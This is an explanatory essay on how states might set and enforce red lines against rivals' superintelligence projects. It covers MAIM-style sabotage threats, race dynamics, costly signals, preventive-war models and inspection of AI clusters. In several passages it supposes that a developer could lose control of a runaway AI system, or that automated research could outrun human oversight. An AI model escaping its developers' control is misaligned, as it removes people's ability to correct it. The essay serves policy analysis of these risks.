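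A government would also struggle to recognise superintelligence in time. People might be unable to write or mark a test that distinguished a system somewhat better than all experts from one vastly better. Outsiders would more likely infer superintelligence from its results, such as a rapid series of scientific discoveries or new weapons, but the owner could keep those secret.

A threat to act once a rival has built superintelligence might be useless. If superintelligence immediately gave the rival a strategic monopoly, the threatening state could no longer respond, and a rival that understood this would have no reason to fear the threat. If the rival instead needed months to turn its new system into weapons, other states could attack its data centres in that time, but a superintelligence would be helping to defend the country.

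Superintelligence is therefore more useful as a description of the outcome to prevent than as a trigger. A government could declare that it would not let any state build superintelligence alone, then decide separately what evidence would convince it that a rival was about to do so. Capability tests could supply some of that evidence, especially if several capabilities began improving much faster at the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to emerge from an intelligence recursion, so they would look mainly for automated research. A government that could not see inside the rival's laboratories might pay more attention to what the rival's leaders said they were trying to build.

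## National AGI projects as signs of intent

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan government body that advises Congress, openly called for a race to AGI. The first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

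The Commission can't start such a project itself, and the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence behind the recommendation threadbare in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024). A rival government might still ask whether the United States was about to seek dominance, and whether the declared aim was enough to justify a response.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a US national AGI project would provoke China. They imagine the US government using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to send AI chips to a compound in the desert. Top researchers would work there with the stated goal of building superintelligence and gaining a strategic monopoly. Satellites could easily observe the compound, and an attacker could destroy it. They expect China would act rather than wait to find out whether the project ended in American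 dominance or a loss of control.

That scenario goes further than the Commission's recommendation, whose stated goal is AGI rather than a strategic monopoly. But Beijing would have little reason to assume the milder goal when the plan is to surpass every human mind and is named after a project that built a weapon. The original Manhattan Project was also secret, so a rival that waited for the United States to declare its aim would have missed the project.

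### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive.
2. If both assumptions are true, a state that is losing the race has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes. Racing therefore raises the risk of war between great powers.
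3. Racing also raises the risk that the developer loses control of its system, because it leaves less time to make the system safe.
4. Even a winner that kept control would endanger its own democracy, since a power that could overwhelm China could also overwhelm domestic opposition.
5. Both states would therefore do better by holding back together than by racing, provided each could trust the other.

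Katzke and Futerman call the choice between racing and holding back a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government values both holding back at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than both holding back, say 5, and each government would race whatever it believed about the other.

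In a trust dilemma, a misread sign can start the race that both sides wanted to avoid. If a harmless American programme lowers China's estimate of p from 60 to 40 percent, China's best choice changes from restraint to racing. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe it is already racing.

Step 5 is the weak point, because officials who expect to win quickly and keep control of their AI will prefer racing alone to joint restraint. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because it could use some of a healthy lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not launch a preventive war in the meantime. The Manhattan Trap gives a government good reason not to race if it believes the risks in steps 2 to 4 are real,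 but the paper can't assure a rival that the government believes this.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice, so a dishonest government can make it as easily as an honest one. A costly signal is an action that does require a sacrifice, so others can learn something about a state that is willing to take it. Mobilising troops in a crisis is a standard example, because it is expensive and a state that didn't care about the outcome would be unlikely to do it.

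Most political talk about winning the AI race is weak evidence of determination, because it pleases voters and investors without committing anyone to build anything. Moving hundreds of thousands of chips from profitable companies to a government laboratory would be much better evidence. It would still not reveal the government's purpose, since a government might do this either to gain dominance or to avoid falling behind.

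A sign is informative only if states seeking dominance are much more likely to show it than other states are. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is seeking dominance. If 80 percent of states seeking dominance would harden their data centres, but 60 percent of other states with large AI projects would too, seeing the rival do so raises the chance only to 13 percent. If only 5 percent of the other states would do it, the chance rises to 64 percent.

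The table below gives an innocent explanation for each of the main signs, and further evidence that would make that explanation less likely. The entries are judgements.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Further evidence for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders say they will reach superintelligence first | They want votes, investment or prestige, or hope to use a lead to improve safety | A large budget and a deadline follow |
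| The government puts chips and researchers in one project | One project is easier to supervise and avoids duplicated work | The government cuts off other developers' access to chips |
| The military or an intelligence agency takes charge | It has the most experience of defending secrets and networks | Weapons programmes get the best models first |
| Work becomes secret | The developer is protecting trade secrets or dangerous methods | The government hides the project's existence as well as its technical details |
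| Sites are hardened | The owner fears terrorists, or the sabotage that rivals have threatened | The owner spends heavily on protecting training but little on protecting commercial services |
| The best models disappear from public use | They are unsafe or too expensive to offer to customers | The owner runs them on a huge scale for research or military work |

Efforts to prevent theft could explain most of these signs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. A responsible government might therefore take the same steps that a government preparing a bid for dominance would: bring in its intelligence agencies, vet the staff, restrict communication and move the most capable models to guarded sites.

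This creates a conflict within MAIM's wider strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to protect models from terrorists and other rogue actors, but the better a state protects its models, the more its project resembles the kind they think rivals would sabotage. Threatening sabotage makes this worse, because even a state with a harmless project then has a reason to harden its sites. Hendrycks and Khoja's point that hardening reveals a state's intentions is therefore much weaker once rivals start making threats.

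### American programmes since 2025

Several American programmes since the Commission's report would look alarming if judged only by their language. President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. The work itself is less dramatic. The Department of Energy is to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into AI tools for research in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear fusion. A suspicious rival might note that the same department maintains American nuclear weapons, but building better scientific tools is very different from trying to build superintelligence.

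On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order that would make any red line against a "superintelligence programme" unclear. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official material. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that it also calls for a proposed federal definition of the term. Until the term is defined, an American document about superintelligence might concern an ordinary chatbot.

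Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force is meant to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the announcement quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Pentagon's chief technology officer is among its leaders. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that Clayton had told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

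The force therefore has an official goal of leading in superintelligence, an intelligence chief in charge and a senior defence official helping to run it. But its announced tasks are those of a policy committee, and none involves training a model. It will coordinate the government's dealings with companies, consumers and religious organisations, and review how the government learns about AI breaches. It also has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's proper role. If the report recommended that the government take control of companies' chips, that would be a much stronger sign of intent than the force's name.

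The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology executives signed on the same day as the renaming order, is weak evidence against a secret US bid for dominance. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as intended, and to try to keep them from hacking other systems "in unintended ways". A government planning such a bid would probably not welcome outside auditors. But the accord is voluntary, and Beijing couldn't learn what a system's designers intended from an audit of whether it works as intended.

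American trade policy is also hard to reconcile with an all-out bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Selling a rival the hardware it needs is better evidence of a state's intent than its leaders' speeches, although it may show only that chip sales are profitable.

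### China's aims

Chinese plans also use the language of leadership. In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70 percent penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027. An American official could cite the 2017 plan as evidence of a bid for dominance, or the 2025 plan as a reason to doubt one.

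Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also don't see the kind of secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Public behaviour is reasonable evidence about China's general policy but poor evidence against a secret project, which would be designed to leave public behaviour unchanged.

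A red line based on declared aims would thus raise alarms over a research programme, a change of vocabulary and a committee, while a government could avoid crossing it by keeping quiet. If states began to enforce such a red line, leaders would soon learn to describe their most ambitious projects as something harmless, such as cancer research. Declared aims are more useful for interpreting other evidence. A government that found a rival secretly concentrating its chips would have more reason for concern if the rival's leaders had also promised to dominate the world.

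### When a company's project counts as a state's

Companies have been much more open than governments about pursuing AGI. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists OpenAI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among those explicitly aiming for AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues write that large corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that superintelligence was the company's ultimate goal. If a company's ambition were enough to cross a red line, the United States and China would both have crossed it.

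A state that treated a company's project as a government one only once the government owned it would react too late. Hastings-Woodhouse says the Defense Production Act might let a US president compel companies to accept contracts and control the supply of computing power. Without nationalising any company, the government could then effectively stop anyone else from training leading models. Lawyers dispute how far these powers extend, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

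At the other extreme, a rival could treat any company that works with the government as part of the state. The Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million, but governments buy software from many companies they don't control. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

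An American executive order of June 2026 made the boundary less clear. It asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American secrets, will use a secret benchmark to decide which models the order covers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order largely as a cyber defence measure. Beijing could equally see it as giving American intelligence exclusive access to new models for up to a month.

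A more useful test would be whether the government can direct what the company builds, use its models without the public safeguards, or deny them to others. Early access alone meets none of these conditions, although it may make it easier for the government to use the models without safeguards. A company whose best model was available only to its country's armed forces would meet at least one condition, regardless of who owned it. To apply this test, a foreign government would need to know the terms of contracts that are often classified, so it would probably judge the company by its country's reputation instead.

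### Showing restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* discusses how a leading state could reassure its rivals. Under this strategy, the United States government would try to convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the means. The country would not have to give up powerful AI.

A state loses nothing by giving private diplomatic assurances it doesn't mean, but signals that require a sacrifice can also fail. Suppose an aggressive state would gain V by exploiting its AI advantage, and signals restraint by accepting a loss of m. If it loses m whatever it does later, exploiting the advantage yields V − m and holding back yields −m, so it will still exploit the advantage. If it loses m only when it breaks its promise, exploiting the advantage yields V − m and holding back yields 0, so it will keep its promise only if m is at least as large as V.

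When a state stands to gain dominance over the world, almost no ordinary penalty is large enough to deter it. A damaged reputation matters less to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, and a financial penalty that looks huge today might be trivial after an AI-driven economic boom. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the power shift problem. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office or the same leaders become more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

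The paper therefore suggests combining several measures, none of which would be convincing alone:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Training doesn't reliably make models follow these documents, and rivals would struggle to check that no other model lacked the rule.
- The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and give more members of Congress access to secret weapons programmes.
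- Congress could demand a say before any first strike. The wording would need care, since one earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A quick attack by AI systems might escape both conditions.
- More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.

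The last idea comes closest to making m large, because computing power would remain valuable in an AI-driven economy. But an aggressive state might recapture the chips, and it is hard to imagine any American government agreeing to the arrangement today.

These signals don't have to be perfect if the rival is unsure that it is in danger. On a simple calculation, a rival attacks only if the chance of being dominated, multiplied by the harm of domination, exceeds the harm of war. Suppose war would be a quarter as bad for China as domination. If China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, it would hold off only if it thought the chance of America using that advantage against it was below 25 percent. If it saw only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, it would hold off as long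 as it thought the chance of America using it was below about 83 percent. A modest gain in trust might then be enough to prevent an attack, although the calculation assumes that an attack would succeed.

Some reassurances could alarm a rival instead. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that new rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that the weapons are close. The government would probably do better to adopt such rules early, when they are less likely to look like a response to a breakthrough.

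Promises about sovereignty also do nothing to reassure a rival that fears a runaway system. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals for a government AGI project are more relevant to that fear. They include a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of new models, and rules that would let either staff or leaders call an emergency pause. A foreign government would find these safeguards much more convincing if it had seen the project actually stop.

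## A rival's lead as against its absolute capability

A government that can't read its rival's intentions could watch the rival's results instead. It could act when the rival's AI reaches a given level, regardless of how good the government's own AI is, or when the rival's AI gets too far ahead. The two rules often lead to the same decision, because the first country to build a very capable system will probably be ahead at that point, but they can also lead to opposite decisions.

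Suppose a single score could measure each country's best AI. China would act under a level rule if the American score reached 100, and under a gap rule if the American score was at least 20 points above China's.

| American score | Chinese score | Level rule | Gap rule | What China has most reason to fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | Hold back | Hold back | Little beyond ordinary competition |
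| 60 | 30 | Hold back | Act | Economic and military disadvantage, and a lead that may grow |
| 110 | 105 | Act | Hold back | Either country losing control of its AI |
| 110 | 70 | Act | Act | American dominance, as well as loss of control |

A red line based on a rival's lead suits a government that fears dominance, while one based on absolute capability suits a government that fears a runaway system. A government with both fears would have to monitor both the lead and the absolute capability.

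Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a large gap will open, because AI advanced at a manageable pace between 2022 and 2025 and China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one. A commenter defending the MAIM paper beneath their article agreed that a state would have less reason for sabotage if it were confident the gap would stay small. But the commenter argued that if development sped up, a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability, so an attempt at an intelligence recursion would be a bid for dominance even if the leader began only slightly ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja later made much the same argument.

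### Why a rising state can't promise restraint

The commenter is worried about a growing lead, and political scientists have long studied why states go to war over a rival's growing power. War is wasteful, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon argued in 1995 that one reason they sometimes fail is that states can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition for war from this idea.

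Rising and declining states would both rather avoid war by having the rising state promise not to exploit its future strength, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. But both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant, so the declining state may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

In Powell's model, two states divide benefits worth 1 in each period, which could be a year, forever. State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. Either can start a war, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on, minus what the war destroyed. War follows if:

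δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

- t is the present year, and t+1 is the next.
- δ (delta) is the discount factor, meaning the value today of 1 received next year.
- B is the present value of all the benefits, now and in the future, and equals 1 ÷ (1 − δ).
- M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the rising and declining states can each expect to gain by fighting in year t. If p is the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys, then M₁ = p(1 − d)B and M₂ = (1 − p)(1 − d)B.

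The left side is how much the rising state's position improves in a year, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting.

Suppose δ is 0.95, so B is 20, and war would destroy a fifth of the benefits. The rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning this year. M₁ is then 6.4 and M₂ is 9.6, so peace saves 4. If the rising state's chance increases to 70 percent next year, M₁ increases to 11.2. The left side is 0.95 × 11.2 − 6.4 = 4.24, which is more than 4, so the declining state attacks. If the chance increases only to 60 percent, the left side is 2.72 and the two can reach a deal.

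At 70 percent, the deal fails because the rising state's best offer is worth less to the declining state than fighting. The rising state could hand over everything this year, which is worth 1. But next year it will be strong enough to insist on 11.2 of the 20, so it can credibly promise to leave the declining state only 8.8, worth 8.36 today. The offer is therefore worth 9.36 in total, while the declining state expects 9.6 from fighting.

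The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance went from 40 to 70 percent in three yearly steps of 10 points, the left side would never be more than 1.2, and the two states could reach a deal every year. In this model, the size of the present lead matters little compared with how fast the balance is about to shift. A government that acted only on the present gap would therefore be measuring the wrong thing, but expectations about future power are harder to observe than present power. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* describes this as an obstacle even for scholars testing the theory on past conflicts.

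For very patient states, Powell shows that the condition reduces to a simpler one from Fearon's model:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, Δ has to exceed 25 percentage points to justify war. If war destroys half, no increase is enough. A nuclear war would probably destroy far more than half of what the United States and China were fighting over, so the model gives little reason to expect either to start one over AI. Sabotage destroys much less. If it destroyed 5 percent, an increase of just over 5 points would justify it. But the model assumes that fighting settles the matter permanently, and sabotage may only delay the rival.

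The theory also implies that inspections can't prevent every attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to have more visibility into each other's projects, which would prevent attacks based on mistaken fears. But both sides in Powell's model know everything and still fight. His example is Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. If inspectors confirmed that an American project was about to leave China far behind, they might strengthen China's case for sabotage.

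### Whether a lead in AI would shift the balance of power

Fearon doubts that AI would produce a shift of this kind between nuclear powers. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI won't let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, vary its routines at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

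The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view, noting that military planners have long considered crippling an enemy's nuclear forces with a first strike. Fearon has the stronger case for the near future, because a first strike fails if even a few of the defender's weapons survive.

But a government might attack over a lead that wouldn't have brought dominance. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent.

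A state could also try to make a rival's lead less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, instead of relying on winning the race or slowing it down. If this worked, the United States could tolerate a larger gap before it had to make threats. A rival might also tolerate an American lead that it expected to be temporary. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that such a state would need reassurance only until the situation changed.

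### Who would attack whom

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI would tempt states into preventive war. They set out variables that affect the pressure to attack and consider three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which uses the same approach.

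This is the reverse of the usual picture of MAIM, in which the country that is behind threatens the one that is ahead, but it fits Powell's model. The state with a reason to fight is the one whose position is about to get worse, and a country with a monopoly on AGI can expect its position to get worse when a rival is close to catching up. The country with the monopoly would also know from experience what AGI was worth, whereas a laggard would have to risk war over a system nobody had built yet. Bertrand Russell's proposal to attack the Soviet Union followed the same logic, since the United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons.

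A narrowing gap can be as dangerous as a widening one. If China drew a red line against a large American lead, and the United States threatened to stop China from catching up, neither could feel safe unless the gap stayed roughly the same size.

In his newsletter, Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the RAND study that telling governments how important powerful AI is might make an attack more likely, because the risk of attack depends on leaders believing in it. He acknowledges that most people would want to inform policymakers anyway, but doesn't think this fully resolves the problem.

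Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. *Demonstrating Restraint* puts Burdette and colleagues at the low end of the range and the MAIM paper at the high end. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing the rivals' best models. Such a country would have little AI progress of its own to lose, but it would still have to expect retaliation.

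### Why a lead in months can mislead

People usually measure the gap between two countries by how many months the laggard takes to match what the leader has already done. The same number of months can be a small or large difference in capability, depending on how fast AI is improving.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that pace, a four-month lead equals 5 points. Suppose the leader then automates its research and improves ten times as fast, gaining 12.5 points a month while the laggard still gains 1.25. The lead grows to about 16 points after one month, about 28 after two, and 50 after four. At four months the laggard reaches the score at which the leader sped up and begins to improve just as fast, so the lead stays at 50 points.

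The laggard stays four months behind throughout, but the gap in capability has grown tenfold, to fifty points. That is more than the gap between GPT-4, which scored about 126, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 and which OpenAI released three and a half years later.

This is only an illustration. It uses the tenfold speed-up from the MAIM paper's example, and the think tank IFP finds that people understand much less about how far automated research would accelerate AI than about whether companies are approaching such automation. The index may not rise in a straight line at such speeds. No one knows how many points would be enough to threaten a nuclear arsenal, and a benchmark score doesn't measure that ability. The laggard might also lack the chips to speed up as much as the leader, and the gap would then keep growing.

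Conversely, if progress slowed to a quarter of its present pace, a four-month lead would be worth only about one point. A red line at "twelve months ahead" would then forbid a trivial advantage, though the same line might permit an overwhelming one during a recursion.

A red line measured in points would avoid this problem but could leave little time to respond. If China set it at 20 points, the leader in the illustration would cross it about six weeks after speeding up. A government that took five months to detect the crossing and decide what to do would respond after the gap had reached its full size.

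### Estimates of the American lead over China

In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that the countries were probably only months apart, and disputed only whether the gap would stay small. Both estimates predate the models of 2026 and AI companies' reports that AI now does a substantial part of their research, so a government shouldn't base a threat on either estimate now.

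Forecasts differ about which country will lead. Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions* reports that Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at the Chinese company Tencent, thinks a Chinese firm could become the world's leading AI company within three to five years. The article also describes China's difficulties in making advanced chips. *Demonstrating Restraint* says there is some chance that the United States will get powerful AI significantly before anyone else.

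Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China, and that they have only a limited time to set the terms of the competition. Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors. But if Washington agreed with the company, China would have to deter the United States from pursuing a lead it considered essential.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. The best models might be months apart, but the gap in hardware is much larger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 could run about 14 times as many copies of the same model as Huawei's Horinger data centre. This would matter a great deal to a government that feared large numbers of automated researchers, but little to one that feared a single clever cyberattack.

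### A lead as a red line

A state can test, imperfectly, whether its own AI has reached a given level. To know whether its lead is too large, it also has to know how good its rival's best unreleased system is. Suppose China threatens to act if the United States gets 12 months ahead, and the true lead is ten months. If each side overestimates the other's secret work, the Americans might think they lead by seven months and the Chinese might think they trail by 13. Beijing would then conclude that the United States had crossed the line while Washington still believed it had five months to spare.

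China could correct the Americans' error by revealing how weak its best system was, but few governments would want to do that in a crisis. Sarah Kreps, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, thinks a long period of such uncertainty is the main danger before AGI. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Transparency would help with this kind of error, but a faster race would give each side less time to correct it.

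*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack. A rival's lead has no natural threshold, such as a special change at 12 months or 20 points, so the threatening state would have to choose a number and persuade its rival that it took the number seriously.

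The leader could also cross the line without doing anything new. If a large Chinese training run failed and set China back by six months, an American lead of eight months would become 14, putting the United States in violation. It could comply only by slowing down or helping its rival, and it would reasonably object to doing either. If it did comply, the slower country would set the pace for both. That would please people who want AI development to slow down, but it would also give the slower country an incentive to fall behind on purpose.

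If China secretly stole the best American model, the United States would overestimate its own lead. But China would still have fewer chips to run the model on, so a red line that compared only each side's best model would make the two sides look more equal than they were.

The leader's export controls also affect the gap. If Washington tightened its restrictions on chips, Beijing could see this as a step towards the forbidden lead. Washington could return to compliance by selling more chips, without pausing its own research. This is an advantage of a gap rule, because it gives the two governments something to bargain over. But the sales would help China build more capable systems, which would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

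The size of a lead also depends on the rival. The United States is much further ahead of Russia than of China, so the same American model might cross a Russian red line but not a Chinese one. Several countries could agree on one limit to how capable anyone's AI can be, but each would need its own limit on the American lead.

A government that mainly feared dominance could choose to act only if its rival was both above a stated level and far ahead. Of the four cases in the table, only the one with scores of 110 and 70 meets both conditions. Under this rule, the government would not act against a harmless lead in weak AI, but it would have to measure both the level and the gap correctly.

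Given the commenter's argument, it may be more practical to leave the gap out of the announced red line and forbid the activity that would widen it fastest. The United States would know whether its own companies had handed their research over to AI, even if it didn't know how far behind China was. China could use its estimate of the gap to decide how urgently to respond. In the illustration, a country one month behind when the leader sped up would end up 12.5 points behind, while a country a year behind would end up 150 points behind.

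## Separating tolerated AI work from destabilizing projects

A state that draws a red line threatens to act against projects that cross it and implicitly promises to leave the others alone. It can keep that promise only if it can tell a rival's destabilizing projects from the rival's chatbots, scientific models and ordinary military software.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

Schelling wrote that the warning "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes "And if you stop I won't." He warned that an adversary who expects an attack anyway has more reason to take the forbidden step, and to take it quickly. A government that expected sabotage even of its harmless data centres might therefore rush to build superintelligence before the sabotage came.

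A simple calculation shows how much the assurance matters. Suppose sabotage would cost a state H, and a forbidden project would gain it G. The state will comply if:

(chance of sabotage if it crosses − chance of sabotage if it complies) × H > G

Let H be 10 and G be 6. If the threatening state attacks 90 percent of destabilizing projects and 10 percent of harmless ones, the left side is 8, which is greater than G, so the rival complies. If it instead attacks half of the harmless ones, the left side falls to 4 and the rival defies the threat. In both cases, the sabotage is equally damaging and equally likely to follow a real violation.

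Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the problem of convincing a rival that the threat won't be carried out if it complies. A general declaration of goodwill doesn't solve this problem. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* explains that the threatening state wants its rival to believe both that the threat is real and that it depends on the rival's behaviour.

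The stronger the deterring state, the harder it is to assure a rival that tolerated AI work will be left alone. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, varying China's power and its record of restraint. Greater power made China's threats more believable but its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. Citizens' answers about an imaginary crisis are weak evidence of what governments would do, but real cases are consistent with them. In one case the paper cites, Tariq Aziz, a senior Iraqi minister, complained to UN weapons inspectors that Iraq could go from 20 to 70 percent compliance and still have no guarantee against attack.

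Covert sabotage can also undermine the trust that normally builds when a state complies and goes unpunished. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcomes of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which gives saboteurs cover. If a state obeyed the red line and its training run then failed, it might wrongly conclude that its rival had sabotaged the run despite its compliance.

An assurance also binds only the state that gives it. Even if China satisfied the United States, Russia might still attack. Washington might keep its chip export controls because of other disputes, and Beijing would see less benefit in complying.

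### One cluster with many uses

*Dual Use Deception*, an article on arms control, argues that states need more intelligence or intrusive inspection to limit a weapon when it is harder to distinguish from its civilian counterpart. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) contrasts a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, with a missile silo, which has no everyday use. He places large AI clusters between the two because outsiders can see the buildings, but one cluster may serve customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

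The models have many uses too. In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis points out that a developer can make progress towards automated AI research without aiming at it. A model that is better at programming in general will probably also be better at programming AI. A government therefore has to ask what the owner is using a model for, because it can't permit coding models and forbid research models as if they were separate products.

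### Four hypothetical facilities

Suppose a rival has four sites with 100,000 advanced chips each, and they look much alike from the air.

One site runs a consumer chatbot. Its traffic rises and falls with customers' waking hours, and most of the text it generates goes to those customers. A heavy load at night would justify questions but wouldn't prove much, because companies use idle chips for training and experiments. The spare capacity could still be dangerous. If customers use 60 percent of the site's 100,000 chips on average, the remaining 40,000 could run 10,000 AI researchers at four chips each. The MAIM paper's illustration also uses 10,000 copies. Besides confirming that the chatbot is real, inspectors would need to know how much work the models do for the company itself, and what that work is.

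Another site trains a scientific model that predicts protein shapes. A rival could tolerate it even at this size if inspectors could confirm that the model's training data and outputs were narrow and that it couldn't write software. Such a model might help someone design a pathogen, but that risk calls for safeguards against terrorists rather than sabotage between superpowers. The site would be more worrying if the "scientific model" were a general system that proposed hypotheses, wrote code to test them and interpreted the results. Its owner could switch that system from chemistry to AI research by changing its instructions. Machine-learning experiments among the site's jobs would be evidence of that switch.

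The third site runs a military planning system. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into command and control, so by their account military use alone can't make a project destabilizing. Scheduling supply convoys is ordinary military competition, but combining data from new sensors to track a rival's submarines and missile launchers goes beyond it, especially if the owner also rehearses a first strike. No armed forces would let a rival's inspectors read their war plans, but much of the evidence of such tracking and rehearsals would come from outside the cluster, in sensor purchases and military exercises.

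The last is a closed cluster with no customers, where thousands of AI systems do research. This looks worst, but the owner might say the systems are working on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. That would be plausible, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that automating such research is a key focus of Anthropic's alignment team. From outside, alignment research would look the same as research on making AI more capable.

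A rival could reasonably tolerate a computing cluster if 200 people chose the experiments and read the results, and the owner used the findings only to test safeguards. The cluster would cross a red line on automated research if 20 people oversaw more results than they could read, and those results shaped the owner's next leading model. Inspectors would need job records and staff interviews to tell the difference.

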